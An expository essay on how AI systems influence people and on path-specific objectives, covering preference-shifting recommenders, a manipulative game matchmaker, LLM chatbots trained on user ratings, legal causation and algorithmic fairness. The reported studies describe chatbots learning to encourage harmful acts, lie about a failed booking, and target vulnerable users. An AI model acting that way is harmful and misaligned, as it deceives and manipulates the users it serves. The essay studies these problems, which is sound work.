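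They suggest that stability may be reasonable to assume for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences. The political example is less reassuring. People keep their political views partly because the influences on them come from many directions, and a single recommender with millions of users may push most of those users in the same direction.

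The remaining influence falls under what Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an impact incentive. This is an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps it score higher or is only a side effect. Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive covers only influence that helps. In the 55% case, the recommender scored by original opinions has an impact incentive on users' fondness for pandas but no instrumental control incentive.

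*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also argues for a broader definition, using the extreme case of an agent trained only to act as randomly as possible. The agent gains nothing by changing what people want, so any change it causes would normally count as an accident. The paper argues for counting such a case as an incentive to influence because this is the more conservative choice. A designer who checks for this kind of influence will catch harm that the narrower test misses, but will also flag benign influence, such as a recommender giving someone a taste for good novels.

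### A recommender that still changes its users

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender, using a set-up from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step some users turn up, and the recommender chooses an article for each. The chance that a user clicks equals their type's interest in that type of article. A click makes users of that type more loyal, so they turn up more often. Users also become more interested in whatever they are shown.

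The recommenders are small neural networks that learn from users' clicks over 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best ones replace the worst. Under the ordinary score, this copying favours recommenders that have attracted predictable users and made them even more predictable. The researchers changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

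The researchers tried all three kinds of baseline. Their default policy was a recommender that picked articles at random. For the state baseline, they wrote a simple rule in which each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly stronger at every step.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, preferences drifted less under all three versions than under ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the researchers intended. Each version added less than 15% to the training time.

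Users' preferences still drifted, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed its users' preferences, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues had seen this effect with their own remedy, which moved each recommender to a new environment at every step so that it would be less likely to benefit from changes it had made. At first the recommenders learned more slowly and preferences drifted less, but the constant moves eventually made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift increased.

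When the researchers removed the incentive, part of the drift disappeared, and the incentive explains only that part. The rest came from recommending articles at all, and from recommending them well. The simulation can't show how large the rest would be for real people, because the researchers assumed that users always become more interested in what they see, and real users also get bored. It also can't show how much of the drift was harmful. The researchers didn't claim to know which preferences users ought to have, so they offer no corrected score like the one in the ice-cream world.

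### Penalising the shift itself

A designer who doesn't trust stability can charge the recommender for changing people, whether or not it gained anything by doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences as an arrow $u$ and an item as another arrow $x$. The user's engagement with the item is $u^\top x$, which is large when the two point the same way. They train the recommender on the sum of three terms:

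$$E\big[\,u_t^\top x_t \;+\; \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t \;+\; \nu_2\, (u_t^{rnd})^\top x_t\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments. The three terms are, in order, the item's value to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under a random recommender natural preference shifts. Ideally they would have used the changes in a person who could see all the available content and choose freely among it, but nobody can collect data on such a person. "Natural" therefore means only that no recommender was steering the user, and does not imply that the shifts are good.

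A path-specific objective with a random policy as its baseline uses the same imagined preferences to predict what the unchanged user would click on, so a change in the real user has no effect on the score. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the real user chooses according to their current preferences, and the second and third terms measure how much the unchanged user would have liked the choice. For example, with arrows of length one, if a user's preferences have moved from 130° to 270°, an item at 270° is worth 1 to them now but would have been worth −0.77 at the start. This lowers the recommender's score even if it changed the user's preferences by accident.

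The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences started near 130°. Users with preferences around 270° made the most predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting people's preferences there. The simulation also assumed, based on a recent economic theory, that users adjust their preferences towards ones more easily satisfied by what they expect to see. Each user interacted with the recommender for ten steps. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted recommender maximises its score at the current step, and the long-sighted one uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total.

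| | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users as they have become | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value to users as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value to users as a random recommender would have left them | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

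The long-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items that would have been worth nothing to its users at the start. The short-sighted recommender without a penalty had no incentive to prepare users for later steps, yet it moved them in the same direction, though less far. Its choices were worth only 1.99 to users as they were at the start, less than a third of what the penalised long-sighted recommender achieved. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' finding that much influence can remain without an incentive.

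With the penalty, the long-sighted recommender's summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. This is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained on exactly that sum. The drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 (about 30%), is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement probably would not.

A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also tried the method with a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded histories. They trained both long-sighted recommenders entirely on this model and then tested them on the true simulated users. The summed scores were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score as 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that manipulative recommender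 look much safer than it was.

The penalty also applies to harmless changes. Someone who would have come to love chess through good recommendations might never have encountered it in a random feed, so their new interest counts against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, because no list of safe shifts will be complete. They also acknowledge that a system which optimised only the second term would be clingy, resisting changes in people's tastes. Neither removing the incentive nor adding the penalty helps designers tell accidental influence from growth that people would welcome. The first leaves accidental influence alone, and the second discourages it along with much of that growth.

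### A sword, a mace and a stand-in variable

Influence can remain through proxies as well as through side effects. Carey and colleagues warned that another variable can act as a proxy for the one an agent is supposed to ignore, and Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman worked through an example from online games.

A program chooses an opponent for each new player to maximise what the player then spends. One trick, described in a US patent, is to match the beginner with a much better player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To stop this, the designers could treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate, and score each match by the purchases they would expect if the ranking had stayed the same.

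In the first version of the game, the program chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword. New players know the swords are equally useful. The longsword costs, say, 2 coins and the flashy sword 10. Losing to either one teaches a beginner that swords are useful, so the choice of opponent affects only the ranking. If the ranking is reset to its original value, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in either case. Both opponents then score the same under its objective, so it might still send in the flashy one by chance.

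Now replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Players use maces and swords differently, so a beginner who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking afterwards | What the player has learned to use | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Equal, as before | Sword | Longsword, 2 coins |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace, 10 coins |
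| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Equal | Mace | Unknown |

The objective depends on the value in the last row, but no player has ever been in that situation. The program's data fit two different rules. One is that players buy the mace if they rank it higher, and the other is that they buy it if they know how to use it. Under the first rule, the last row is worth 2 coins and the objective works as its designers intended. Under the second, it is worth 10 coins and the program will send in mace-wielders just as it did before.

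Data from more players of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ranking and the skill change together in every one of them. An experiment might settle the question, unlike in the recanting witness problem, where even the results of every possible experiment leave the answer open. The company could teach some beginners to use a mace in a tutorial, with no humiliating defeat, and see what they buy. With opinions it would be much harder to change one without the other, since an article that informs people about a politician usually also changes what they think of that politician.

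A large data set would probably include a few players who learn to use the mace and still rank the weapons equally, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The program would then base its treatment of every player on what the artist did. Its behaviour might be surprisingly sensible or completely crazy, and the designers would have trouble predicting which.

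Armstrong and Gorman also give a general reason to expect the problem. A program with no information about rankings will learn that a certain kind of match, and the skills players have after it, go together with high spending. If the designers then add the ranking and hold it fixed, the association between those skills and spending may weaken, but there is no general reason for it to disappear.

The second rule could also be true, and players buy the mace because they have learned to use it. In that case the program's prediction is correct and the designers have computed the path-specific objective perfectly. The objective still favours the mace, because the designers blocked the path through the ranking and left the path through the skill open. Better data would not change this, and the player loses the same 8 coins.

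Armstrong had earlier proposed a counterfactual that avoids stand-ins, in which the agent plans as if a future random event will turn out a particular way. Nothing that exists when the agent acts carries information about such an event, so nothing can stand in for it. A person's opinions are much harder to hold fixed because they are already connected to almost everything the person knows and does.

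### Two replies

Tom Everitt, who helped develop the theory of control incentives, agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still affect it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. In his view, the concept describes only an agent's instrumental goals. He and his co-authors added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer.

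Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here. Everitt seems right about the definition, and Armstrong seems right about how much it should reassure a designer. The theorem applies to an agent that is optimal for the objective in the designers' diagram. A program that learned the second rule from data is optimal for a different set of equations, in which skill plays the role of ranking, so the player still ends up with the mace even though the diagram is correct.

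Holtman replied that the problem was smaller than it looked but would remain. The diagram still has an arrow from the agent's choice to the player's ranking, which Holtman considers a clear warning that influence may continue. He prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive, where others say they remove it. If skill is a proxy for ranking, the designers can score each match as if neither had changed.

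But the choice of opponent affects spending in other ways. An opponent who is sure to win and steal everything the beginner owns will also increase sales, because the beginner has to replace what was lost. The designers could block that path too, and then the next one, but each block makes the program less able to serve its purpose. Holtman points out that anyone who intends to block every such path could more easily pick opponents at random.

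Holtman also doubted that designers could obtain the original opinions the method needs. A recommender has too few clicks from any one person to reconstruct what that person thought beforehand, so in practice it would have to group similar users and pool their data. Pooled data mix people who have seen many posts with people who have seen few, which makes original opinions harder to separate from influenced ones. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from people who have each seen only one post. Holtman agreed that this would work, but it would leave much less data and might make the recommendations far worse. No scoring rule can help if every available post changes people's opinions.

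### Language models and user feedback

A single chatbot reply can change what people know, what they believe and how they feel about the conversation, which gives an optimiser many possible stand-ins. Companies also have commercial reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can do. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the result, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They did this in four settings:

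| Setting | What improved the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire | Support for the desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
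| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to pick them out from these hints, and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

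Path-specific objectives would probably help less here than the word "manipulation" suggests. In the therapy and political settings, users already have their desires and opinions before the chatbot says anything, and each conversation lasts only one exchange. If the designers scored replies by users' original preferences, encouragement and flattery would score just as well. As with the panda post that has a 55% chance of a click, the harmful option wins even if nobody's preferences change.

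In the booking setting, the path to a good rating runs through the user's false belief that they have a ticket. Designers could treat that belief as delicate and score each reply as if the user knew the booking had failed, which would remove the reward for lying about it. But the chatbot also learned to cast doubt on the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), and sometimes to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Casting doubt works by changing how much the user wants to go, so the designers would have to anticipate that path and block it too.

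The method best fits the case of the undecided user. A reply affects what the user does, which then affects later ratings, so there is a definite path to cut. But Williams and colleagues themselves call this setting unrealistic, because the harmful action always leads to a good experience.

They tested two remedies, neither of which blocks a path. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. Much the same happens in the game when the ranking is held fixed but the skill is not. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

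These results come from simulated users and a model that is small and old by the standards of 2026. They show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they give little idea of how often it happens in commercial systems. The researchers argue that the results should still be taken seriously because only a small minority of real users would need to give feedback of this kind for this to happen.

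Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured manipulation in six newer language models without training them on feedback. They ran the models through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks, including bargaining, sales and sorting a user's email. Models that manipulated a lot in one task did not reliably do so in another. Over the first five tasks, the average correlation between the tasks' rankings of the models was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. A remedy's success in one task may therefore be weak evidence that it will work in another.

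Zaman and colleagues also varied how much a model stood to gain, from no incentive to a large one. In bargaining, this had a larger effect than anything else they varied. In the sales task it had little effect, and how much models misled buyers depended mostly on how bad the product was. The incentives were part of the scenario, not the objective the models were trained on, so the result doesn't test path-specific training. It does suggest that a model's immediate gain is a poor predictor of whether it will mislead people.

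*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) measured how 120 participants responded to neutral replies and to replies written to exploit authority, urgency, social pressure or moral appeals. On an index from 0 to 1 that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, neutral replies averaged 0.22 and appeals to authority 0.58. Some of the effect remained a week later. These figures need caution because the paper gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same pair of measures. Because the replies were designed to manipulate, the study examines how manipulable people are but leaves open how stable they are when nobody is trying to influence them.

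None of these three studies tested a remedy that blocks a path. The nearest test is the MONA experiment with loan applications, which cut the influence of a summary on later rewards but involved no users or ratings. A closer test would be simple to run in Williams and colleagues' setting with the undecided user. For each reply, the simulator could estimate what the user would have decided after a neutral answer, then the rating they would have given had they made that decision. If the chatbot still learned to leave out the risks, the researchers could look for the stand-in, starting with the small group of users most likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

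## Where the choice of paths carries a value judgement

To run that test, someone would first have to write the neutral reply. One person might think a neutral reply lists the risks and leaves the decision to the user. Another might want it to recommend seeing a doctor, or to decline to discuss the matter. The simulator could calculate an effect relative to any of these replies, and the results would differ.

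Whoever applies a path-specific method has to make several choices of this kind. More data rarely helps, and the reasons for choosing one way or the other are often moral.

### How much of the chain to draw

In the clinician example, part of the effect counted as direct because the graph had an arrow from the recommendation to the patient that didn't pass through any person. In a real ward, a nurse prepares the drip. Suppose the nurse always prepares what the AI recommends, and we add the nurse to the graph and count the preparation as a human response. If we now hold people to what they would have done after a fluids recommendation, the patient never gets the vasopressor, so recovery stays at 0.44 and the direct effect falls from 0.14 to 0. The total effect of 0.34 now passes entirely through people.

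Neither graph is wrong. An analyst can expand almost any arrow into a chain like this, because there is nearly always something between a cause and its effect that they could have recorded.

Many people would object that the preparation shouldn't count as a response because the nurse had no real discretion. That seems right, but it is a claim about what nurses are answerable for, and the graph doesn't show whether it is true. A hospital that expects its nurses to question doubtful orders has more reason to count the preparation than one that expects them to carry out every order.

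A chatbot that only talks can affect the world only through people who read its words, so once the causal graph includes the reader's understanding, its messages have no direct effect on anything that happens later. A developer who was responsible only for direct effects would then be responsible for nothing the chatbot said. To hold the developer responsible for some of it, we have to distinguish between paths that all run through the same reader, such as one through a true belief and one through panic. The boundary of the person is also a choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how someone evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions, and notes that designers would have to decide where this state ends and the outside world begins.

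### Loyalty and preferences

Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty out of the delicate state in their recommender study because they thought it "fine to build loyalty by giving a good service". But in their simulation, any click raises loyalty, and a click shows only that the article interested the user. Loyalty would therefore also rise for someone who keeps clicking on upsetting news at two in the morning.

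A designer who thought compulsive use was the main harm of recommenders would treat loyalty as delicate too. This would move one variable from the robust part of the state to the delicate part without changing the formula. The researchers were content that loyalty changed about as fast as under ordinary training, but this designer would conclude from the same curve that the method had failed.

### Which default to compare with

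Suppose a video app can show a user clips about gambling, chess or music, and scores each clip by the clicks it would get if the user's preferences had developed under some default. The following percentages are invented:

| Default | Gambling | Chess | Music | Clip chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's preferences | 30% | 20% | 25% | Gambling |
| Preferences after months of random clips | 15% | 25% | 20% | Chess |
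| Preferences after months without the app | 5% | 10% | 20% | Music |

All three defaults remove the app's incentive to change the user from now on, but they lead the app to recommend different clips. Using yesterday's preferences respects what the user currently wants, even if the app created the taste for gambling. Random clips would have introduced the user to chess, which some people would call broadening and others interference. The third default takes life without the app as the standard, although the user might have spent those months on a worse rival app.

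*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* asks a broader question: when a person's preferences can change, which preferences should we use to judge what an AI does? It compares eight answers:

| Standard | Preferences that judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Allows almost any influence that people later approve of |
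| Initial | Those the person started with | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those at the present step, ignoring later steps | Makes the AI less capable and still permits some influence |
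| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often permits only inaction |

The paper puts path-specific objectives in the row for natural shifts, but a path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline is closer to the row for initial preferences.

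The standards give different results in one of the paper's examples, where an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates each exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Over three steps, the real-time standard gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so the AI converts him. Under the final standard, the AI converts him even if there is only one step, because Bob looks back on it as a believer. Under the initial standard, the AI leaves him alone, as most people would want. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI meets him, the initial standard requires the AI to keep him one, and even to convert him again if he recovers. The last standard in the table permits only inaction, because Bob as he is now objects to every exposure.

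The same numbers could describe an AI that can encourage a child to practise the piano. The child hates the idea, but after some practice would be glad of every lesson. Many people would want the AI to do here what seemed outrageous in Bob's case. The paper makes the same point about its own examples, and concludes that the formal structure alone may sometimes not determine the right standard. This is a stronger obstacle than missing data, because the equations already contain everything about Bob's preferences and how they change.

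Protecting a person's original preferences doesn't always prevent influence, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet. He then dislikes the life, but the AI keeps him in it.

Each of these toy examples was built to show that some standard can fail, so they don't show how often any of the standards would fail in a real product. The paper expresses cautious optimism that designers can find acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without a theory of which preferences count. But a company that chooses one of these standards applies it to all of its users at once, whereas a friend who gives bad advice affects one person and usually hears about it.

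### Who answers for the interaction

Suppose a regulator holds developers liable whenever an AI's direct effect on the chance of a harm exceeds 0.2, and suppose the probabilities in the clinician example are for a dangerous complication instead of recovery. The direct effect is 0.24 if it includes the interaction of 0.10, and 0.14 if the interaction is counted as part of the effect through people. The developer is therefore liable only if the interaction is counted as part of the AI's direct effect.

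Courts often avoid dividing a shared effect like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm and sufficient only together, each person is commonly liable for all of it. Under a similar rule, the AI's developer would answer for 0.24 and the clinicians for 0.20. These add up to 0.44, more than the total effect of 0.34, because the rule counts the interaction twice. It does so because its purpose is to decide whom the victim may claim from, and the victim still can't collect more than the whole loss. Some courts do divide damages between the defendants, partly by the strength of each one's causal connection, and so face the same problem as the regulator.

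A regulator could choose based on what each rule would encourage. Making developers responsible for the interaction gives them a reason to test their systems with the clinicians who will use them, while making clinicians responsible gives them a reason to check more of the AI's recommendations. Either rule may be good policy, but we can't use either to determine how much of the harm the AI caused.

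### Whether a response is the person's own act

Lawyers have long argued about when one person is responsible for what another person did in response. They usually divide causation into two parts. The first is the but-for test, a counterfactual like those in earlier sections. The second is proximate cause, the requirement that the connection be close enough for liability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is controversial whether this second part is a question of fact or of policy.

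In their classic book on the subject, Hart and Honoré held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, traces the idea to the view that an act governed by one person's will can't also be another person's doing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. The defendant had supplied a drug to the victim, who injected himself with it and died. The defendant hadn't pressured him, so the judges treated the injection as the victim's own choice.

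Under this principle, an AI would not be responsible for effects that come about through people who acted freely and knew what they were doing. A clinician who read a bad recommendation, thought about it and followed it would be responsible for the result. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Anglo-American law sets stricter conditions. The later person must act with great culpability, which usually means intentionally, and negligence isn't enough. They must also act without coercion and independently of any motive the defendant supplied, and be a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk. In the most common case, a clinician follows bad advice in good faith and doesn't meet these conditions, so under this version of the doctrine the AI's developer might still be liable.

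*Novus Actus and Beyond* also argues that judges don't apply the "free, deliberate and informed" test consistently. The man in *Kennedy* was addicted to the drug, so he was an odd example of free choice. In another case, a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons, knowing she would die without it. Her decision was deliberate and informed, but the court held her attacker responsible for her death. When police officers return fire and kill a hostage, courts may hold the police liable for negligence and still treat the hostage-taker as a cause of the death.

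In a more recent case, *Wallace*, the defendant threw acid over a former partner, who suffered catastrophic injuries. More than six months later he asked doctors in Belgium for euthanasia, which they lawfully provided. The trial judge ruled that the defendant had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to let the jury decide whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury then convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder. A better causal graph would not have settled the case, because the judges and jurors knew what had led to what and disagreed about whose act the death was.

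The article prefers the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person could straightforwardly cause another's voluntary act. Feinberg compared the first person's influence to pulling a trigger. If slight influence is enough, most of the explanation lies in the character of the person who reacts, and the act is mainly theirs. If it takes overwhelming influence, the act also belongs to the person who exerted it. Feinberg also thought that the more a reaction is to be expected, the less it breaks the causal connection, even if it is voluntary. On this view responsibility is a matter of degree, whereas under Hart and Honoré's test the later act either breaks the causal connection or doesn't.

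Manipulation complicates the comparison with a trigger, because a manipulator looks for people who need only a slight push. In *Field*, the defendant spent months secretly drugging a man and making him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink a large amount of whisky, hoping it would kill him. Although the man knew he was drinking whisky, the trial judge told the jury that his choice was informed only if he knew the drink was meant to cause his death. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this reasoning strained and relies on the months of manipulation instead. It argues that someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the person needed only a slight push.

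That exception matters for AI systems that learn from feedback. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of users who would respond well to harmful encouragement. On the simple version of Feinberg's test, those users' reactions would be mostly their own, because other people would not have reacted that way. Under the exception, selecting those users would count against the chatbot or the company that trained it.

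A recommender is designed to predict how people will respond, so as it improves, more of their responses become expectable. If responsibility depends on expectability, its operator would become responsible for more of what users do simply because the predictions had improved. That may be fair if the operator could have used those predictions to prevent harm. It is harder to defend if a worse recommender would have caused the same harm without anyone being able to foresee it.

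Courts also say that intended consequences are never too remote, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* justifies this by arguing that someone who wants to cause a harm already has every reason not to act. A path-specific objective removes intention in Farquhar and colleagues' technical sense. This might help a company show that it never set out to change its users, but it wouldn't help against the claim that the company should have foreseen the change.

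### Chatbots in court

Several American lawsuits now raise these questions about chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI said his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

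OpenAI also argued that Adam Raine's misuse of the product had "directly and proximately" caused the harm or contributed to it, "in whole or in part", as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports from the Guardian's coverage. His act would replace the chatbot's as the legal cause if it caused all of the harm, or share that role if it caused only part. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI cited his statements to ChatGPT about having repeatedly reached out to people in his life, so a causal graph of the case would need nodes for those people too.

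In their suit, by contrast, the parents claim that the chatbot told their son his thoughts were valid and then gave him dangerous information. Under the legal test, a later act breaks the chain of causation only if its motive was independent of the defendant. OpenAI's position is stronger if the thoughts were entirely his own, but if the chatbot strengthened them, it helped create his motive. His age also makes it harder to treat his act as the free and informed choice of a responsible adult.

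The dispute also depends on the reference action. The 100 or more referrals count in OpenAI's favour if the alternative is no chatbot at all, but make no difference if the alternative is a chatbot that gave the same referrals and withheld the dangerous information. Both are legitimate counterfactuals. The second fits a claim that OpenAI should have designed the product differently, and is usually the more useful comparison for a product people will use anyway.

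Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead in May 2025, writing that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the chatbot, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The judge was ruling on whether the companies owed a duty of care, based on the lawsuit's allegations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so a jury will probably never decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

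Other suits concern users who harmed someone else. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports a claim by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University. A mass shooting is about as culpable as an intervening act can be, so it is a much better candidate for a break in the chain of causation than a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's request to dismiss a suit over the shooting also relies on foreseeability. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A third kind of suit alleges that OpenAI designed its AI in a way that deluded a mentally unwell man and led him to violence. If that is true, he may not have been a responsible agent, and the chatbot supplied his motive. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied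 to ChatGPT* reports a ruling that lets this case run alongside a similar one in a state court but doesn't settle causation.

In a simple causal graph, all these cases look the same, with an arrow from the chatbot to a person and another from the person to a death. The legal differences between them are age, motive, mental state and what the company could foresee. An analyst could add nodes for some of these, but would still need a rule for how much each should reduce the company's responsibility.

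### Fair and unfair paths

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms face a very similar problem. They want to know whether a decision depends unfairly on someone's sex or race, but not every causal path from sex or race to the decision seems unfair. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) explicitly compares fair and unfair causal paths to the ones that path-specific objectives include and exclude.

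The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one department admits 20% of its applicants and another admits 60%, both regardless of sex. If 80% of women and 20% of men apply to the competitive department, the university admits 28% of women and 52% of men. Sex has no direct effect on admission, and the whole 24-percentage-point gap passes through the choice of department.

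*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how researchers have formalised the problem. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along particular causal pathways, which need not be all of them. Chiappa calls a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person's sex or race been different along the unfair pathways only. If the direct path is the only unfair one, an admission decision $D$ is fair to a woman when

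$$D(a', X(a)) = D(a, X(a))$$

where $a$ is her actual sex, $a'$ is the other one and $X(a)$ is the department she chose. On the invented numbers, both departments pass. If we also call the path through department choice unfair, the test becomes $D(a', X(a')) = D(a, X(a))$, and the university as a whole fails. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that when every path counts as unfair, path-specific fairness turns into ordinary counterfactual fairness.

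Whether the gap counts as unfair therefore depends on how we label the path through department choice. *Causal Machine Learning* calls it not unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) is more careful and accepts the gap provided that department choice is under the applicant's control. This is close to Hart and Honoré's test, because it treats the applicant's free choice as ending the university's responsibility.

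But we can also expand the arrow from sex to department choice. Perhaps schools steered girls away from the subjects taught in the less competitive department, or that department had a reputation for treating women badly. Perhaps the university had decided to fund fewer places in the subjects that women preferred. All of these explanations produce the same admissions data and the same 24-point gap. To label the path fair, we must already have decided that the university should not be held responsible for any of these obstacles. We can then calculate how much of the gap is due to that path, but the calculation can't show whether the label was right.

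The fairness literature mostly acknowledges that choosing paths involves a value judgement. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice of impermissible pathways to ethical standards and context. Counting only causal paths also excludes associations between race and a decision that aren't effects of race. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that causal definitions of fairness permit these associations, while health disparities researchers include them. Such an association could arise if a historical cause affected both a person's racial classification and the neighbourhood they grew up in.

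A deeper objection is that race may not be something that can have a path-specific effect. Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, argue that a total or mediated "effect of race" is often ill-defined, because nobody can change a person's race while leaving the rest of their history as it was. An experimenter can change the name on a job application, but that tests how employers react to a perceived race, not what it is like to live as a member of that group. Nabi, a co-author of the paper, had helped to introduce the path-specific definition of discrimination.

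Ou and colleagues instead ask how much a gap would shrink if the groups had the same distribution of something policy can change, such as insurance. Using US survey data on about 20,000 adults in each of 2009 and 2016, they found that differences in socioeconomic status and health accounted for the largest parts of the gaps in healthcare spending. Insurance also mattered, especially for Hispanic people, but health behaviours such as smoking mattered very little.

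This avoids imagining a change of race, but it still involves value judgements. The researchers first adjust for background characteristics, including family poverty as a stand-in for conditions early in life. Their measure therefore excludes any part of the gap that reflects those conditions, although some people would consider that part the worst of the injustice. They also discuss another widely used definition, which excludes differences that patients' treatment preferences justify. As with department choice, that works only if we are willing to treat those preferences as the patients' own.

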